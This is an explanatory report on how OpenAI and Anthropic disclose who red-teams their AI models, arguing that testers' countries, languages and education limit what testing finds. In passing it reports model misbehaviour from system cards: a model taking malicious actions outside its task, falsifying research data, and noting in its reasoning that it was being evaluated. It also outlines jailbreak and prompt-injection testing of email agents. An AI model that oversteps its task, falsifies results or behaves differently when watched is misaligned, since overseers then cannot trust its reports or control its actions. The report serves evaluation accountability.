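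OpenAI also didn't say which subjects the testers from each country covered. One red teamer found that GPT-4o could follow research-level quantum physics. If that person came from Brazil, Brazil would count as one of the 29 countries even if nobody had asked the model about Brazilian politics. Most readers outside the usual countries would care more about how many people who knew their country tested for bias, hate speech and disinformation, and that number could be zero even if the overall count was high.

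The phases had 170 places in total, and OpenAI did not say how many people took part in more than one phase. If 105 people took part overall, 40 might have tested the early versions and a different 65 might have tested the later ones. In that case, nobody who had seen the early failures would have checked whether OpenAI had fixed them. It is equally possible that all the early testers came back. Either way, only ten people tested the earliest versions, so most of the 29 countries probably had no tester in that phase.

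The figures also don't show whether the testers still leaned towards people with degrees or industry experience, which was the other half of the GPT-4 admission. OpenAI published nothing about the education of GPT-4o's testers, and their 26 fields are mostly university subjects and professions. A hundred people from 29 countries, all with doctorates, would be more international than GPT-4's testers, but they might still miss what a tenant or a market trader would notice.

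### How OpenAI tested GPT-4o beyond American English

GPT-4o can take in and produce speech, so it might work less well for people with some accents than for others. To check, OpenAI collected 27 English voice samples from speakers in a wide range of countries and used Voice Engine, its speech generator, to read test questions aloud in those voices. It compared the results with those for three of its own standard voices.

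On four tests of knowledge and common sense, GPT-4o scored slightly but not significantly lower with the 27 voices. OpenAI also found that the model refused harmful requests equally consistently across the voices. These results are useful evidence about accents, but all 27 samples were in English, and a generator reading a fixed script is an easier test than a real conversation. OpenAI acknowledged that the method might miss differences in intonation, background noise and people talking over one another. It would also miss differences in vocabulary, since every voice read the same words.

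Ahmad and colleagues report that the range of voices and accents in the red teamers' recordings helped OpenAI build the evaluations. Red teamers also noticed that GPT-4o sometimes spoke languages other than English with a non-native accent. Someone who speaks only English would be unlikely to catch this, so it is the clearest sign in the card that the testers' languages affected what they found. OpenAI did not report which languages were affected or how often this happened.

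OpenAI looked most closely at other languages in a separate project on five African languages. It worked with outside researchers and fluent speakers to translate two existing English tests, one of school science and one of questions that people often get wrong because of misconceptions. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for GPT-4o and for GPT-3.5 Turbo, an older model.

| Language | Science, GPT-3.5 Turbo | Science, GPT-4o | Misconceptions, GPT-3.5 Turbo | Misconceptions, GPT-4o |
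|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 80.3 | 94.8 | 53.6 | 81.4 |
| Swahili | 62.1 | 86.5 | 40.0 | 64.4 |
| Hausa | 26.1 | 75.4 | 29.1 | 59.2 |
| Amharic | 6.1 | 71.4 | 26.1 | 55.4 |
| Northern Sotho | 26.9 | 70.0 | 29.3 | 59.1 |
| Yoruba | 27.3 | 65.8 | 28.3 | 51.1 |

GPT-4o improved greatly in all five languages. OpenAI wrote that the gap with English had narrowed for every language on both tests, but some gaps grew in its own figures. From GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-4o, the gap on misconceptions grew from 13.6 to 17.0 points for Swahili and from 25.3 to 30.3 for Yoruba. From GPT-4 to GPT-4o, every gap narrowed except Swahili's on the science test, which grew from 6.2 to 8.3 points. OpenAI also attributed the jump from 6.1 to 71.4 per cent to Hausa, but the card's table lists it under Amharic.

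The researchers also worked with fluent speakers of Amharic, Hausa and Yoruba to write a new reading test, which avoids the limits of translation. GPT-4o got about 60 per cent right in Hausa and Yoruba. In Amharic it answered 44.2 per cent of 77 questions correctly, only two more than GPT-4. OpenAI mentioned the Hausa improvement in its text but reported the Amharic result only in the table.

These tests measure what GPT-4o knows and understands, not whether it refuses to write, in Hausa, an attack on an ethnic group. OpenAI thanked the ten people who worked on them separately from the red teamers, and no name appears on both lists. OpenAI did measure refusals, and broke the results down by text and speech and by type of harm, such as extremist propaganda or instructions for self-harm, but not by language. Readers can therefore find out how well GPT-4o answers science questions in Hausa,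 but not how well its safeguards work in that language. The GPT-4 documents left the same gap for Swahili.

OpenAI tested the political persuasiveness of GPT-4o's voice only on Americans, surveying more than 3,800 people in states where one party was sure to win the Senate race. Recorded clips of the model shifted opinions 78 per cent as much as human recordings did, and live conversations with it shifted them 65 per cent as much as conversations with a person. Based on these results, OpenAI rated the persuasion risk from voice as low. It is unknown whether the rating holds for voters in Indonesia or Brazil, who would hear the model in another language and argue about different issues.

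### o1 and Sora

Two more cards followed in December 2024. On the 5th, OpenAI (2024) published the system card for o1, a model that works through a problem at length before it answers. OpenAI reported that the US and UK governments' AI safety institutes had evaluated a version of o1 before its release, but did not include their results. The card therefore reaches at least the fourth level of disclosure, which is naming the organisations that did the testing.

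OpenAI also had members of its Red Teaming Network converse freely with GPT-4o and o1 side by side, without knowing which was which, and rate the answers for safety. It asked them to explore whatever risks their own expertise suggested. This open-ended exercise gives testers with unusual knowledge the most room to use it, but the ratings also depend heavily on who takes part. If most of the testers lived in the US, they might well have rated an answer as safe that would alarm people in Mumbai.

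The other red teaming of o1 covered deceptive alignment (a model that only appears to share its developers' aims), AI research, hacking, and breaches of OpenAI's content policy. All but the last are the kind of risks that OpenAI had described in 2023 as "top of mind" among academics and AI firms. OpenAI reported automated tests for bias. In one, it varied the age, race and gender of an imaginary patient and asked whether the patient should get priority for a kidney transplant. This tests for a harm of allocation, which OpenAI had largely neglected for GPT-4, but OpenAI chose the three traits itself and did not include caste or religion.

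OpenAI's *Sora System Card* (2024), on a model that generates video, followed four days later. Its external red teamers were "located in nine different countries", and between September and December they tested more than 15,000 generations, or videos produced by Sora. The account of the red teaming gives the number of countries but contains no admission of skew. The card also doesn't give the number of testers, so readers can't tell whether twenty people or two hundred tested the videos.

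OpenAI reported that GPT-4o's testers had backgrounds in 29 countries and that Sora's testers were located in nine. The lower number for Sora doesn't show that testing had become narrower, because people living in nine countries could easily have backgrounds in more.

The Sora card also gives a larger number that is easy to misread. OpenAI gave early access to more than 300 users from over 60 countries, who made more than 500,000 requests. Most were artists, designers and filmmakers, invited to help OpenAI make Sora more useful for creative work. OpenAI used their requests in its safety tests, which helped to widen the range of material, but these users were making films and had not been asked to attack the model. The people who tried to make Sora fail came from nine countries.

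Testers need local knowledge to judge some of the risks of generated video. OpenAI noted that a protest scene can be legitimate art or, if someone presents it as a real event, disinformation. To judge how convincing and dangerous a fake protest in Dhaka would be, a tester needs to know what people there would believe. A tester anywhere could find other problems, such as the red teamers' discovery that medical or science-fiction settings weakened Sora's safeguards against sexual content.

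| Card | Date | What OpenAI published about the external testers | Level of disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4V | September 2023 | 25 names | Names of people only |
| DALL·E 3 | October 2023 | 16 names | Names of people only |
| GPT-4o | August 2024 | More than 100 testers, 45 languages, 29 countries, 26 fields, 97 names and 3 organisations | Composition figures |
| o1 | December 2024 | Two government institutes, and the use of the Red Teaming Network | At least names of organisations |
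| Sora | December 2024 | Nine countries and more than 15,000 videos tested | Composition figures |

### The white paper on external red teaming

Two weeks before the o1 card, OpenAI published a general account of how it works with outside testers. In it, Ahmad and colleagues write that systems with many uses need testing by people with "diverse perspectives and worldviews". They say the ideal team may vary by model in six ways: professional background, education level, gender, age, geographic location and languages spoken. Of these, OpenAI's disclosures for GPT-4o covered professional fields, with a list, and countries and languages, with totals, but not the testers' education, gender or age.

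OpenAI did not commit to publishing any of this. Ahmad and colleagues treat disclosing testers' backgrounds as optional, and they suggest neither a minimum level of disclosure nor a format that would let readers compare testers across models.

Ahmad and colleagues also list six limitations of red teaming:

- Results go out of date as models change.
- The work costs a lot of time and money.
- Testers can suffer psychological harm from the material.
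- Findings can help people misuse the model.
- Testers gain an unfair head start in research or business from early access.
- As models improve, testers need ever more knowledge to judge their answers.

Tester skew is not among them. Ignorance probably doesn't explain the omission, since the white paper cites the GPT-4 card, and two of the paper's four authors, Lama Ahmad and Pamela Mishkin, had also worked on the DALL·E 2 risk document. They may have seen skew as a flaw in one team that better recruitment could fix, rather than as a limitation of the method. But OpenAI had made a more general point in 2023, that selection itself introduces biases, and every red team has to be selected.

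Some of the listed limitations would also make skew among testers harder to correct. As testing requires more specialist knowledge, testers will tend to have more education. Ahmad and colleagues add that psychological harm is a particular concern for people from marginalised groups, whom developers often most need to recruit. A tight budget also favours testers who are easy to find and pay.

### Wider recruitment or different reporting

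OpenAI dropped the admission starting with the GPT-4V card, before the new network could have supplied any testers, so better recruitment cannot explain the change. OpenAI kept admitting faults in its models and tools but stopped mentioning any in its choice of testers. In the GPT-4V card, it wrote that improving performance in the languages of its users worldwide was increasingly critical. A week later, it conceded that DALL·E 3 tended towards a Western point of view, and in the Sora card it warned that software for estimating people's ages may be less accurate for some racial groups.

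Recruitment probably changed too. The number of testers rose from more than 50 for GPT-4 to more than 100 for GPT-4o, and most of those named were new. OpenAI had asked for geographic diversity and second languages when recruiting them, and the finding about accents suggests that at least some used their languages. The team was therefore probably less concentrated in the US, Canada and the UK than GPT-4's.

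Readers can't tell how much less geographically concentrated the later team was, because OpenAI never published a count of countries for GPT-4. Fifty experts with mostly American, Canadian or British ties could still have backgrounds in fifteen or twenty countries, in which case 29 countries would be a modest gain for a team twice the size. OpenAI could settle the question by reporting what share of each team lived in those three countries.

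## OpenAI's system cards of 2025 and 2026

OpenAI reported that the people who tested its video generator Sora in 2024 were in nine countries. The *Sora 2 System Card* (2025) does not give the number of testers, countries or languages. Neither does the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which covers the most capable model OpenAI had broadly released by then. Later in the month the Astra card was published, OpenAI added appendices to it on two cheaper models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, and on "dots", agents that run continuously and handle tasks such as a user's email and shopping.

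| | Sora 2 | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6 Sol and Luna (appendix) | Dots (appendix) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Date | 30 September 2025 | 3 September 2026 | 22 September 2026 | 29 September 2026 |
| Outside testers | Members of OpenAI's own network | Five named organisations and four unnamed ones | None mentioned | Unnamed external teams |
| Number of external testers | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
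| Countries | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
| Languages | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
| Professions or degrees | Not stated | Experience of red teaming OpenAI's models, for the four unnamed organisations | Not stated | "Highly technical" red teamers who know OpenAI's systems well |
| Organisations named | None | UK AISI, Apollo Research, SecureBio, Irregular, Gray Swan | None | None |
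| Admission of skew | None | None | None | None |

The only languages that OpenAI names anywhere in the Astra card are programming languages, such as C++ and Rust.

The main part of the Astra card reaches the fourth of the five levels of disclosure by naming testing organisations. The Sora 2 card is harder to place, because OpenAI confirmed that outsiders took part but neither named nor described them. The appendix on Sol and Luna is at the lowest level, silence. OpenAI's own results show large differences between the three models, although it may have thought that the outside testing of Astra was enough for the two cheaper ones. On a fixed set of hostile prompts about severe biological harm, Astra refused 98.2 per cent, Sol 81.3 per cent and Luna 73.0 per cent.

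By September 2026, OpenAI had released its most powerful model without publishing the counts. These documents don't show when it stopped publishing them, or whether it gave any for models it released in between, such as GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

### Staff and outsiders

Both internal and external testers worked on Sora 2, according to its system card. In the card's overview, OpenAI mentioned only the "internal red teamers" it had worked with to identify new risks, and it repeated that sentence on the web page that introduces the card, again without mentioning other testers. Later in the card, OpenAI explained that external testers from its Red Teaming Network had tried to make Sora 2 produce sexual content, extremism, political persuasion and other forbidden material, and had suggested improvements to the safeguards. The card is therefore poor evidence that OpenAI had moved its testing in-house.

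OpenAI did not disclose which members of the network tested Sora 2, and in the acknowledgements it thanked only its internal teams.

The testers' backgrounds affect the results OpenAI published. OpenAI gathered thousands of hostile prompts through red teaming, ran them through a version of the model that doesn't refuse requests, and turned the graded videos into an automated test. Its safeguards caught 95.52 per cent of the unsafe political persuasion videos and 96.82 per cent of those involving extremism or hate. If the red teamers wrote mostly about American elections, the political persuasion figure mostly measures how well the safeguards catch unsafe videos about American elections.

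For Astra, OpenAI's own experts supervised some of the most demanding tests. They had the model attack a widely used web browser and the core of an operating system, and they were not allowed to give it any ideas. Astra broke into a version of the browser after 29 hours. The experts then found that this version lacked some of the usual protections, and Astra needed another 12 hours to defeat the official release. Where the experts grew up makes little difference here, because an exploit either works or it doesn't. OpenAI also had an outside company, Irregular, test Astra's hacking skills, so staff had not replaced outsiders in this field either.

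OpenAI's staff also supplied much of the test material. To estimate how often Astra would misbehave when used for work, the company replayed 54,218 coding tasks from its own employees. An automated monitor flagged 34 serious cases for Astra and 73 for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI cautioned that this result is more useful for judging risk inside the company than safety outside it, because internal and external use differ.

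That caution is the closest OpenAI comes in the Astra card to the 2023 admission. OpenAI identifies an unrepresentative group and the conclusion it weakens. But the caution concerns the people whose tasks OpenAI replayed, and OpenAI gave no similar warning about the people who attacked the model or judged its answers. OpenAI could have stated which countries and languages its internal red team works in without identifying any employee.

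### Organisations in place of individuals

OpenAI's move from individuals to organisations is much clearer. It thanked dozens of people by name for testing GPT-4 and GPT-4o, but for Astra it thanked no individual testers and described work by five organisations.

| Organisation | What it tested | One of its findings |
|---|---|---|
| UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute | Whether Astra stays within the limits of a task, and how easily people could monitor its reasoning | In simulated hacking tests, Astra took malicious actions outside its task in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions did not mention internet access |
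| Apollo Research | Deception and sabotage | Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs of one simulated research task |
| SecureBio, a nonprofit | Biological knowledge, and refusal of dangerous requests | Astra refused 82.9 per cent of the requests that SecureBio thought it should refuse |
| Irregular, a security company | Hacking | Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges involving real software and hardware |
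| Gray Swan, which builds tools for attacking AI systems | Hidden instructions that try to hijack the model | An estimated 8.5 per cent of attacks succeeded when the attacker had 15 attempts |

Organisations can do work that a lone expert with ten hours to spare cannot. UK AISI, for example, built a new test from recent cases in which models had attacked real software projects, and OpenAI published the unflattering results. Readers can also look up an organisation's earlier work more easily than they can trace dozens of individuals.

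All five organisations worked on biology, hacking, deception or control of the model. OpenAI describes no outside testing of how Astra discusses politics, religion or ethnic groups, the subjects that its 2023 warning singled out.

OpenAI printed several frank statements about the limits of the outside testing. Apollo had three days to test Astra and could read its reasoning on only two of them. It found that the reasoning often contained statements that Astra was being evaluated, and concluded that low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence either way. UK AISI cautioned that it had tested a narrow range of behaviour and that Astra might act differently outside a simulation. OpenAI printed no equivalent warning about who did the testing.

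OpenAI disclosed less about four other groups, which it calls "private red-teaming organizations". They looked for jailbreaks, methods of getting around a model's safeguards. OpenAI let them see which part of the safeguards had blocked each attempt, so weak points were easier to find. OpenAI presents its long relationships with these groups as an advantage, since their testers already know its policies, grading criteria and safeguards.

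In its 2023 open call, OpenAI had instead emphasized new perspectives. Experienced attackers waste less time on methods that no longer work, but people who have all studied the same policies are also likely to search in the same places. Brundage and his co-authors had expressed a similar concern about pooled red teams.

The four organisations found no jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria. To qualify, an attack had to get the model to do something OpenAI's policies were meant to block, without making the model much worse at the task. These criteria are a sensible way to rank attacks on a known list of dangers, but they can't be used to find out whether the list is incomplete. A tester who got Astra to write the vegetarians-only notice for a Mumbai apartment block would have nothing to report unless OpenAI's policies already covered that kind of exclusion.

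A reader could reasonably ask OpenAI which languages the four organisations worked in, whether they could choose their own subjects, and how many people did the work. OpenAI could publish those facts without naming the organisations.

### Automated attacks

Automated testing has grown greatly. OpenAI estimates that one measured part of its automated red teaming of Astra would have taken a single standard AI processor 200,000 hours, or almost 23 years. The estimate covers only Astra's computing, not that of the models attacking it. In a post on preparing Astra for release, OpenAI wrote that it had also strengthened GPT-5.6's safeguards with jailbreaks from "intensive automated red-teaming".

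The hours people spend on testing have increased too. Outside testers spent roughly 2,000 hours at most on GPT-4. An OpenAI spokesperson said red teaming for GPT-5 took about 5,000 hours, according to SC Media, although that figure includes work by staff. SC Media also reported that at least three groups of researchers claimed to have jailbroken GPT-5 anyway. The number of hours gives readers some idea of how hard people tried, but doesn't show what they knew to try.

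Much of the automated work relies on GPT-Red, a model that OpenAI built to attack its other models. Attackers of this kind wrote the fixed set of prompts on which Astra did so much better than Sol and Luna. OpenAI took half of those prompts from an attacker it had not used in training, so that Astra could not succeed just by recognising familiar tricks. That result is good evidence about new tactics, but the prompts covered only biology, violence and hacking, so it provides no evidence about other subjects.

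OpenAI based another set of automated attackers on exercises by its internal red team. These attackers adapt over a long conversation, but their attacks probably omit any subject that the team overlooked, however long they run.

OpenAI has also begun to simulate users. To test how Astra treats people in mental distress, OpenAI ran long conversations in which simulated users responded to the model's answers. This can expose problems that appear only after many messages, and it spares human testers some upsetting work. But people in different places describe despair differently, and some mention headaches or tiredness before sadness. OpenAI did not disclose what languages its simulated users wrote in or what backgrounds it gave them.

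Real conversations make up for some of this, because millions of users will raise subjects that no red team would think of. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes two sets of test conversations in multiple languages, one of them designed to represent what people type into ChatGPT. For Astra, OpenAI again built tests from difficult conversations with users. For GPT-5, though, another model graded the answers against OpenAI's policies, and it could have passed a harmful answer such as the vegetarians-only notice.

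The appendix on dots gives the best reason to doubt that automation has made human testers unnecessary. OpenAI sent the agents 50,000 simulated emails, including 16,600 attacks by GPT-Red, and none of the attacks succeeded. GPT-Red also failed in another 2,638 attempts in which it could revise an email after seeing how a dot had responded. Human red teamers failed at many things too, such as getting a dot to send data to an outside address. But in September 2026 they were still finding weaknesses in how dots handled sensitive information and when they asked for permission, and OpenAI changed its instructions as a result. The comparison isn't exact, because OpenAI may have run the automated attacks after making those changes, and the people tried a wider range of methods.

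### Doctorates as a qualification

In 2023 OpenAI described its testers' education as a source of bias. The Astra card mentions doctorates only as a qualification, mostly where it explains how OpenAI measured the model's knowledge of biology.

Each test in the table compares Astra with human experts. The pass mark is roughly the score that the best fifth of the experts reached, and a higher score suggests that the model could help a novice with difficult laboratory work.

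| Test | Experts who took it | Pass mark | Astra's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problems in virology experiments | 36 virology experts | 31% | 55.78% |
| Errors in published laboratory procedures | 19 scientists with doctorates and over a year of laboratory experience | 54% | 41.36% |
| Errors in unpublished procedures | 12 scientists with doctorates | 36.4% | 48.44% |

OpenAI is right to want scientists here, because someone who has never grown a virus can't provide a useful benchmark for growing one. Which scientists it recruits still matters, because the pass mark in a group of twelve is close to the third-best score. Replacing two or three of them could move the mark by several points, though probably not by the twelve that would change Astra's result.

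The two views of education are compatible, since GPT-4's testers also had to judge politics and hate speech, where a doctorate is little help. But OpenAI does not repeat its 2023 warning where it would still apply. It describes the testers of dots as highly technical and deeply familiar with its models and systems, and presents this only as a strength, though most people who give a dot access to their inbox will be neither. The testers did try broad and permissive instructions that a careless user might give, but they had to imagine what such a user would write.

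OpenAI gives no number for the people who attacked Astra, though it still counts others who helped. Besides the scientists in the table, it reports that 14 outside experts advised on pass marks for newer biology tests, and that 25 scientists and biosecurity leaders attended a two-day workshop on future risks. The *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) mentions more than 170 mental health experts who helped to improve how ChatGPT responds to people in distress. The *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) refers to nearly 200 early-access partners who gave feedback on real uses. These people set standards, gave advice or tried out a product, but a hurried reader could easily mistake them for red teamers.

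### The case for specialists and the case against

OpenAI's models have become more dangerous in fields that few people understand. The company sorts severe risks into levels, and the top two are High and Critical. In biology, a model rated High could meaningfully help a novice create a known threat, and one rated Critical could help an expert create a new one. In August 2025, OpenAI decided to treat the reasoning version of GPT-5 as High in biology as a precaution. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026), GPT-5.4 Thinking was the company's first general-purpose model with safeguards for High capability in hacking. Astra later became OpenAI's first model to reach Critical in hacking, meaning it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step.

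Testing such models requires specialists. In one of SecureBio's tests, on evading the checks meant to stop people from obtaining dangerous DNA, Astra produced the first answer SecureBio had seen that earned full marks on both criteria. On closer review, SecureBio's experts doubted that the method would be efficient or reliable in practice. A layperson would have had only the full marks to go by. OpenAI uses such evidence to decide which safeguards a model needs, so an error in either direction could leave a model with too few safeguards or too many.

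There are also good reasons to keep the group small. Some of the outside testers worked with versions of Astra that had fewer safeguards, and OpenAI withholds the details of its biological scenarios because they could help an attacker. Every additional tester is another person who could leak those details. These reasons justify choosing specialists for the most dangerous subjects, and perhaps keeping some of their names secret.

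They don't justify leaving out everyone else. Testing Astra's answers about a landlord's notice or a rumour about an ethnic group requires no secret material, so a tester in Nairobi could do it with the same access as any customer. The harm in each case is far smaller than an epidemic's, but far more likely on an ordinary day. Almost all the outside work OpenAI describes for Astra concerns the kind of risks it had called "top of mind" among academics and AI firms.

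Even hacking depends partly on local knowledge. The people who attacked dots impersonated colleagues and posed as shopping websites, and GPT-Red gave its emails realistic senders. Realistic senders differ from place to place. An urgent request from a manager in Jakarta may use different titles, courtesies and payment services from one in San Francisco, and an employee in Jakarta may be less free to question it. None of the 16,600 attack emails succeeded, but OpenAI did not disclose what language they were in. If they were all in American business English, an Indonesian company learns little from that result.

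The need for secrecy also can't explain the missing counts. Criminals would gain nothing from learning that Astra's testers lived in twelve countries and worked mainly in English, but the company in Jakarta would then know to run its own tests before giving a dot access to its accounts.

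## What other developers and the rules say about testers

In 2022, the year before OpenAI's admission about GPT-4, Google and Anthropic (the developer of the Claude models) published research papers with demographic figures for their testers. Most of these testers were crowdworkers, people who find short paid tasks online.

### Google's LaMDA paper

*LaMDA* (2022), a paper on Google's conversational language model of the same name, has an appendix about the people who talked with the model and those who rated the safety of its answers. In it, the researchers conceded that these crowdworkers "may not be fully reflective of the user base". For example, people aged 25 to 34 were overrepresented, which the researchers had expected given how they recruited.

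Google therefore reached the top level of disclosure by admitting skew, and it supported the admission with figures. It also chose a demanding comparison, since a team that perfectly mirrored the US population would still be a poor match for a chatbot with most of its users in India and Brazil.

Google counted 106 volunteers and 20 crowdworkers in the group that collected conversations, but it counted volunteers again each time they came to another session because it had removed the details that identified them. Google's table describes the safety raters as US crowdworkers. Where they lived probably matters at least as much as their age, because people in different countries disagree about what is offensive.

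The researchers suggested two remedies, broader recruiting and some form of statistical estimation. Statistics can help with ratings when, for example, a pool has only a few raters over 60, because a developer can give their ratings more weight. But weighting can't supply the opinions of a group with no members in the pool, or prompts that nobody thought to write.

### Anthropic's 324 crowdworkers

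Anthropic began its research on red teaming in 2022, before it released Claude. *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022) describes a red team of 324 US-based crowdworkers. Anthropic found 307 on Amazon's Mechanical Turk and 17 on Upwork, a marketplace for freelancers. They tried to make an AI assistant say harmful things in conversation and produced 38,961 attacks.

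Anthropic asked the crowdworkers to fill in a short survey modelled on the US census, and 115 of them did.

| Group | Number among the 115 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 60 | 52.2% |
| Under 25 | 0 | 0% |
| 65 or older | 2 | 1.7% |
| White | 94 | 81.7% |
| Black | 10 | 8.7% |
| Asian | 3 | 2.6% |
| Hispanic | 1 | 0.9% |
| College degree or higher | 74 | 64.3% |
| No disability | 106 | 92% |

Ganguli and colleagues concluded that the crowdworkers "may not be fully representative of the U.S. population". They reported that 79 per cent of the crowdworkers were White, against 75.8 per cent in the census, and 66 per cent had a college degree, against 32.9 per cent. Both crowdworker figures differ slightly from those in their own table, but not enough to matter.

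The difference in education is by far the larger of the two. Mechanical Turk is a website for casual work, yet its users were disproportionately graduates, as OpenAI's hand-picked experts later were. An open call for testers, such as OpenAI's in 2023, may therefore correct the skew in education less than one would hope.

Only one of the 115 respondents in the table chose Hispanic, in a country where almost a fifth of the population is Hispanic. Ganguli and colleagues did not comment on this. The answers add up to 115, so the survey probably allowed only one answer per person, and some Hispanic people may have chosen White. Even so, readers can't assume that anyone on this team knew which insults Mexican Americans hear.

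The survey covers only the people who answered it, and most of the attacks may have come from others. About 50 crowdworkers produced some 80 per cent of the attacks, or more than 600 each, while the rest averaged fewer than 30. It is unclear how many of those 50 took the survey. Anthropic had collected its data anonymously, so it also could not check whether people from different backgrounds tried different attacks or succeeded more often. OpenAI's later count of its GPT-4o testers' countries also does not show who did most of the work.

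Pay may also have made the attacks less varied. On Mechanical Turk, Anthropic paid $7.50 to $9.50 for each set of five conversations, which came to at least $15 an hour. Paying by the set rewarded speed, and some people saved time with a template, asking for an insulting term that started with a given letter for one group after another.

### What the crowdworkers missed

Anthropic's staff also attacked the models informally and found successful methods that the crowdworkers had not used. One was to ask the model to play a malevolent character or enter "4chan mode", named after a web forum known for offensive posts.

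No crowdworker tried to get malicious code out of the models, although Anthropic had trained them partly on code. Ganguli and colleagues thought a group with more domain experts might have tried, and they did not know whether the crowdworkers who asked for bomb-making instructions could judge the answers.

These gaps have more to do with what the crowdworkers knew than with their race or age. The survey could not have revealed them, because it covered degrees but not fields of study or jobs. OpenAI's list of thirteen fields for GPT-4, by contrast, would have shown that someone had tested hacking and chemistry, but not that the team had almost no Hispanic members.

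Ganguli and colleagues suggested asking specialist organisations to test the areas that crowdworkers could not judge. Anthropic has since done so, but using specialists in chemistry or hacking does not correct the skew in testers' countries or languages.

### How the crowdworkers' judgements shaped the models

The crowdworkers influenced the models as well as testing them. At each turn of a conversation, they saw two possible answers and picked the more harmful one. Anthropic deliberately gave them no definition of harm. It used their choices to train a second model to score how harmless an answer is, then trained some of its assistants to give answers that scored well.

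Suppose a crowdworker in Ohio had asked for the notice about vegetarian tenants in Mumbai and received two answers, one that politely explained the rule and one that added a rude remark about meat eaters. The crowdworker would probably pick the rude one as more harmful, and the scoring model would learn that the polite one is better. A tester from Mumbai might have rejected both, but the method could not record that.

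The same scores also served as a measure of progress, and by that measure the larger assistants trained on them were harder to attack. The crowdworkers' own ratings of how well their attacks had worked showed no clear trend with size. Both measures depend on the same kind of people, but the more encouraging scores come from a model trained on their earlier choices.

The reviewers did not agree closely on what counted as a success either. Anthropic had three of them rate 1,000 of the conversations again. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance, agreement among the reviewers and the original crowdworker was 0.32. It rose to 0.49 when Anthropic reduced the ratings to yes or no, and to 0.55 among the three reviewers alone. If people hired through one website disagree this much, adding testers from other countries may well lower agreement further. A developer could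 mistake the lower agreement for poor work when the new testers had noticed something real.

Ganguli and colleagues ended with a list of questions for the field, starting with "Who should red team and why?" They also observed that most organisations have strong incentives not to share what their red teams find.

### Anthropic's admission in 2024

Anthropic returned to the subject in a June 2024 blog post, *Challenges in red teaming AI systems*, which reviewed its methods, from expert testing to automated attacks. The company conceded that most of its red teaming "takes place in English", typically from the perspective of people based in the US, and called this a "lack of representation".

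Anthropic's wording is clearer than OpenAI's in 2023 because "based in the United States" refers to where people live, which OpenAI's "ties" did not. It also covers Anthropic's red teaming in general rather than the team for a single model, so it applied to whichever Claude model a reader was using at the time. Unlike OpenAI, however, Anthropic did not say which results to doubt.

As a step towards a remedy, Anthropic described a project with Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority and the AI Verify Foundation. It covered English, Tamil, Mandarin and Malay, and subjects relevant to people in Singapore. Choosing languages and subjects together avoids the weakness of translated prompts. But the results don't represent every place where people speak those languages. For example, a Tamil speaker who grew up in Singapore may know little about how caste affects renting in Chennai.

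Anthropic suggested that efforts led by the public sector could encourage local people to test AI systems. This worked in Singapore, which had a public body willing to take part. Many countries have no such body, but a company that sells its model there can hire local testers without waiting for a government to organise them.

Elsewhere in the post, Anthropic named outside partners for particular subjects: Thorn for child safety, the Institute for Strategic Dialogue for elections, and the Global Project Against Hate and Extremism for radicalisation. Testers' backgrounds matter a great deal when the subject is politics or hatred, but Anthropic did not say which countries' elections or which extremist movements these partners had covered. Readers therefore can't tell for whom the results hold.

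In the post, Anthropic also praised a 2023 exercise at DEF CON, a hacker conference in Las Vegas, where thousands of people, many without a technical background, attacked models from Anthropic and other developers. Anthropic hoped that such events would draw more diverse people into the work. A large public event brings in people a company would never think of recruiting, but this one was mostly limited to those who could travel to Las Vegas.

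### The Claude models of 2026

By 2026, Anthropic's account of its crowdworkers was much shorter. The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, published in July, has a two-sentence section on them. Anthropic wrote that it hires workers through data platforms for tasks that include "adversarial testing", and that it expects fair pay and safe conditions "regardless of location". The section doesn't give the number of workers or name any country or language. In 2022, Anthropic had reported how many crowdworkers it used, which websites they came from, what it paid them and how the survey turned out.

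Anthropic also says in the Opus 5 card that it ran most of the evaluations itself, so the backgrounds of its staff matter at least as much as those of outsiders, particularly for the tests of political even-handedness and election integrity. For elections, Anthropic introduced a new set of long test conversations, on which Opus 5 gave fewer failed or borderline answers than its predecessor. How well that result applies to an election in Kenya depends on whether the people who wrote the conversations had Kenya in mind.

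The card also reports multilingual performance on three tests, GMMLU, MILU and INCLUDE. Like GPT-4's exam results in Swahili, these measure what the model can do in a language, not how well its safeguards work in that language.

The outside testers Anthropic has named for its recent models are organisations. In the Opus 5 card, Anthropic reported work by UK AISI on hacking and on how well the model's behaviour matches Anthropic's intentions. It named METR in the card for its next models, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1. For the model after those, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) credits METR and an evaluator called Frontier Design. The opening summary of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 mentions outside testing of how far the model could speed up AI research but does not name the tester.

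In November, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, two versions of one model with different safeguards. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), UK AISI, Frontier Design and METR tested the model before release. These disclosures name the testing organisations, so they reach at least the fourth level, as OpenAI's did for GPT-6 Astra.

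Naming a testing organisation is useful when readers can compare its public results with the developer's. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the blogger thezvi made such a comparison for the speed of AI research. Anthropic believed that using the new model internally did not double the pace of its research. METR had just estimated that AI was speeding up research inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly as much as 3, though this estimate was for a later internal model. The blogger therefore argued that Anthropic could not confidently rule out a doubling.

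The same commentary shows that a tester's name can reveal little about how much testing it did. From the details of METR's report, thezvi suspected that METR had been able to run few tests of its own. Some of the evidence METR listed came from Anthropic, such as that the model did better than earlier ones on research tasks. METR had also tested an early version that was stronger at AI research than the released model.

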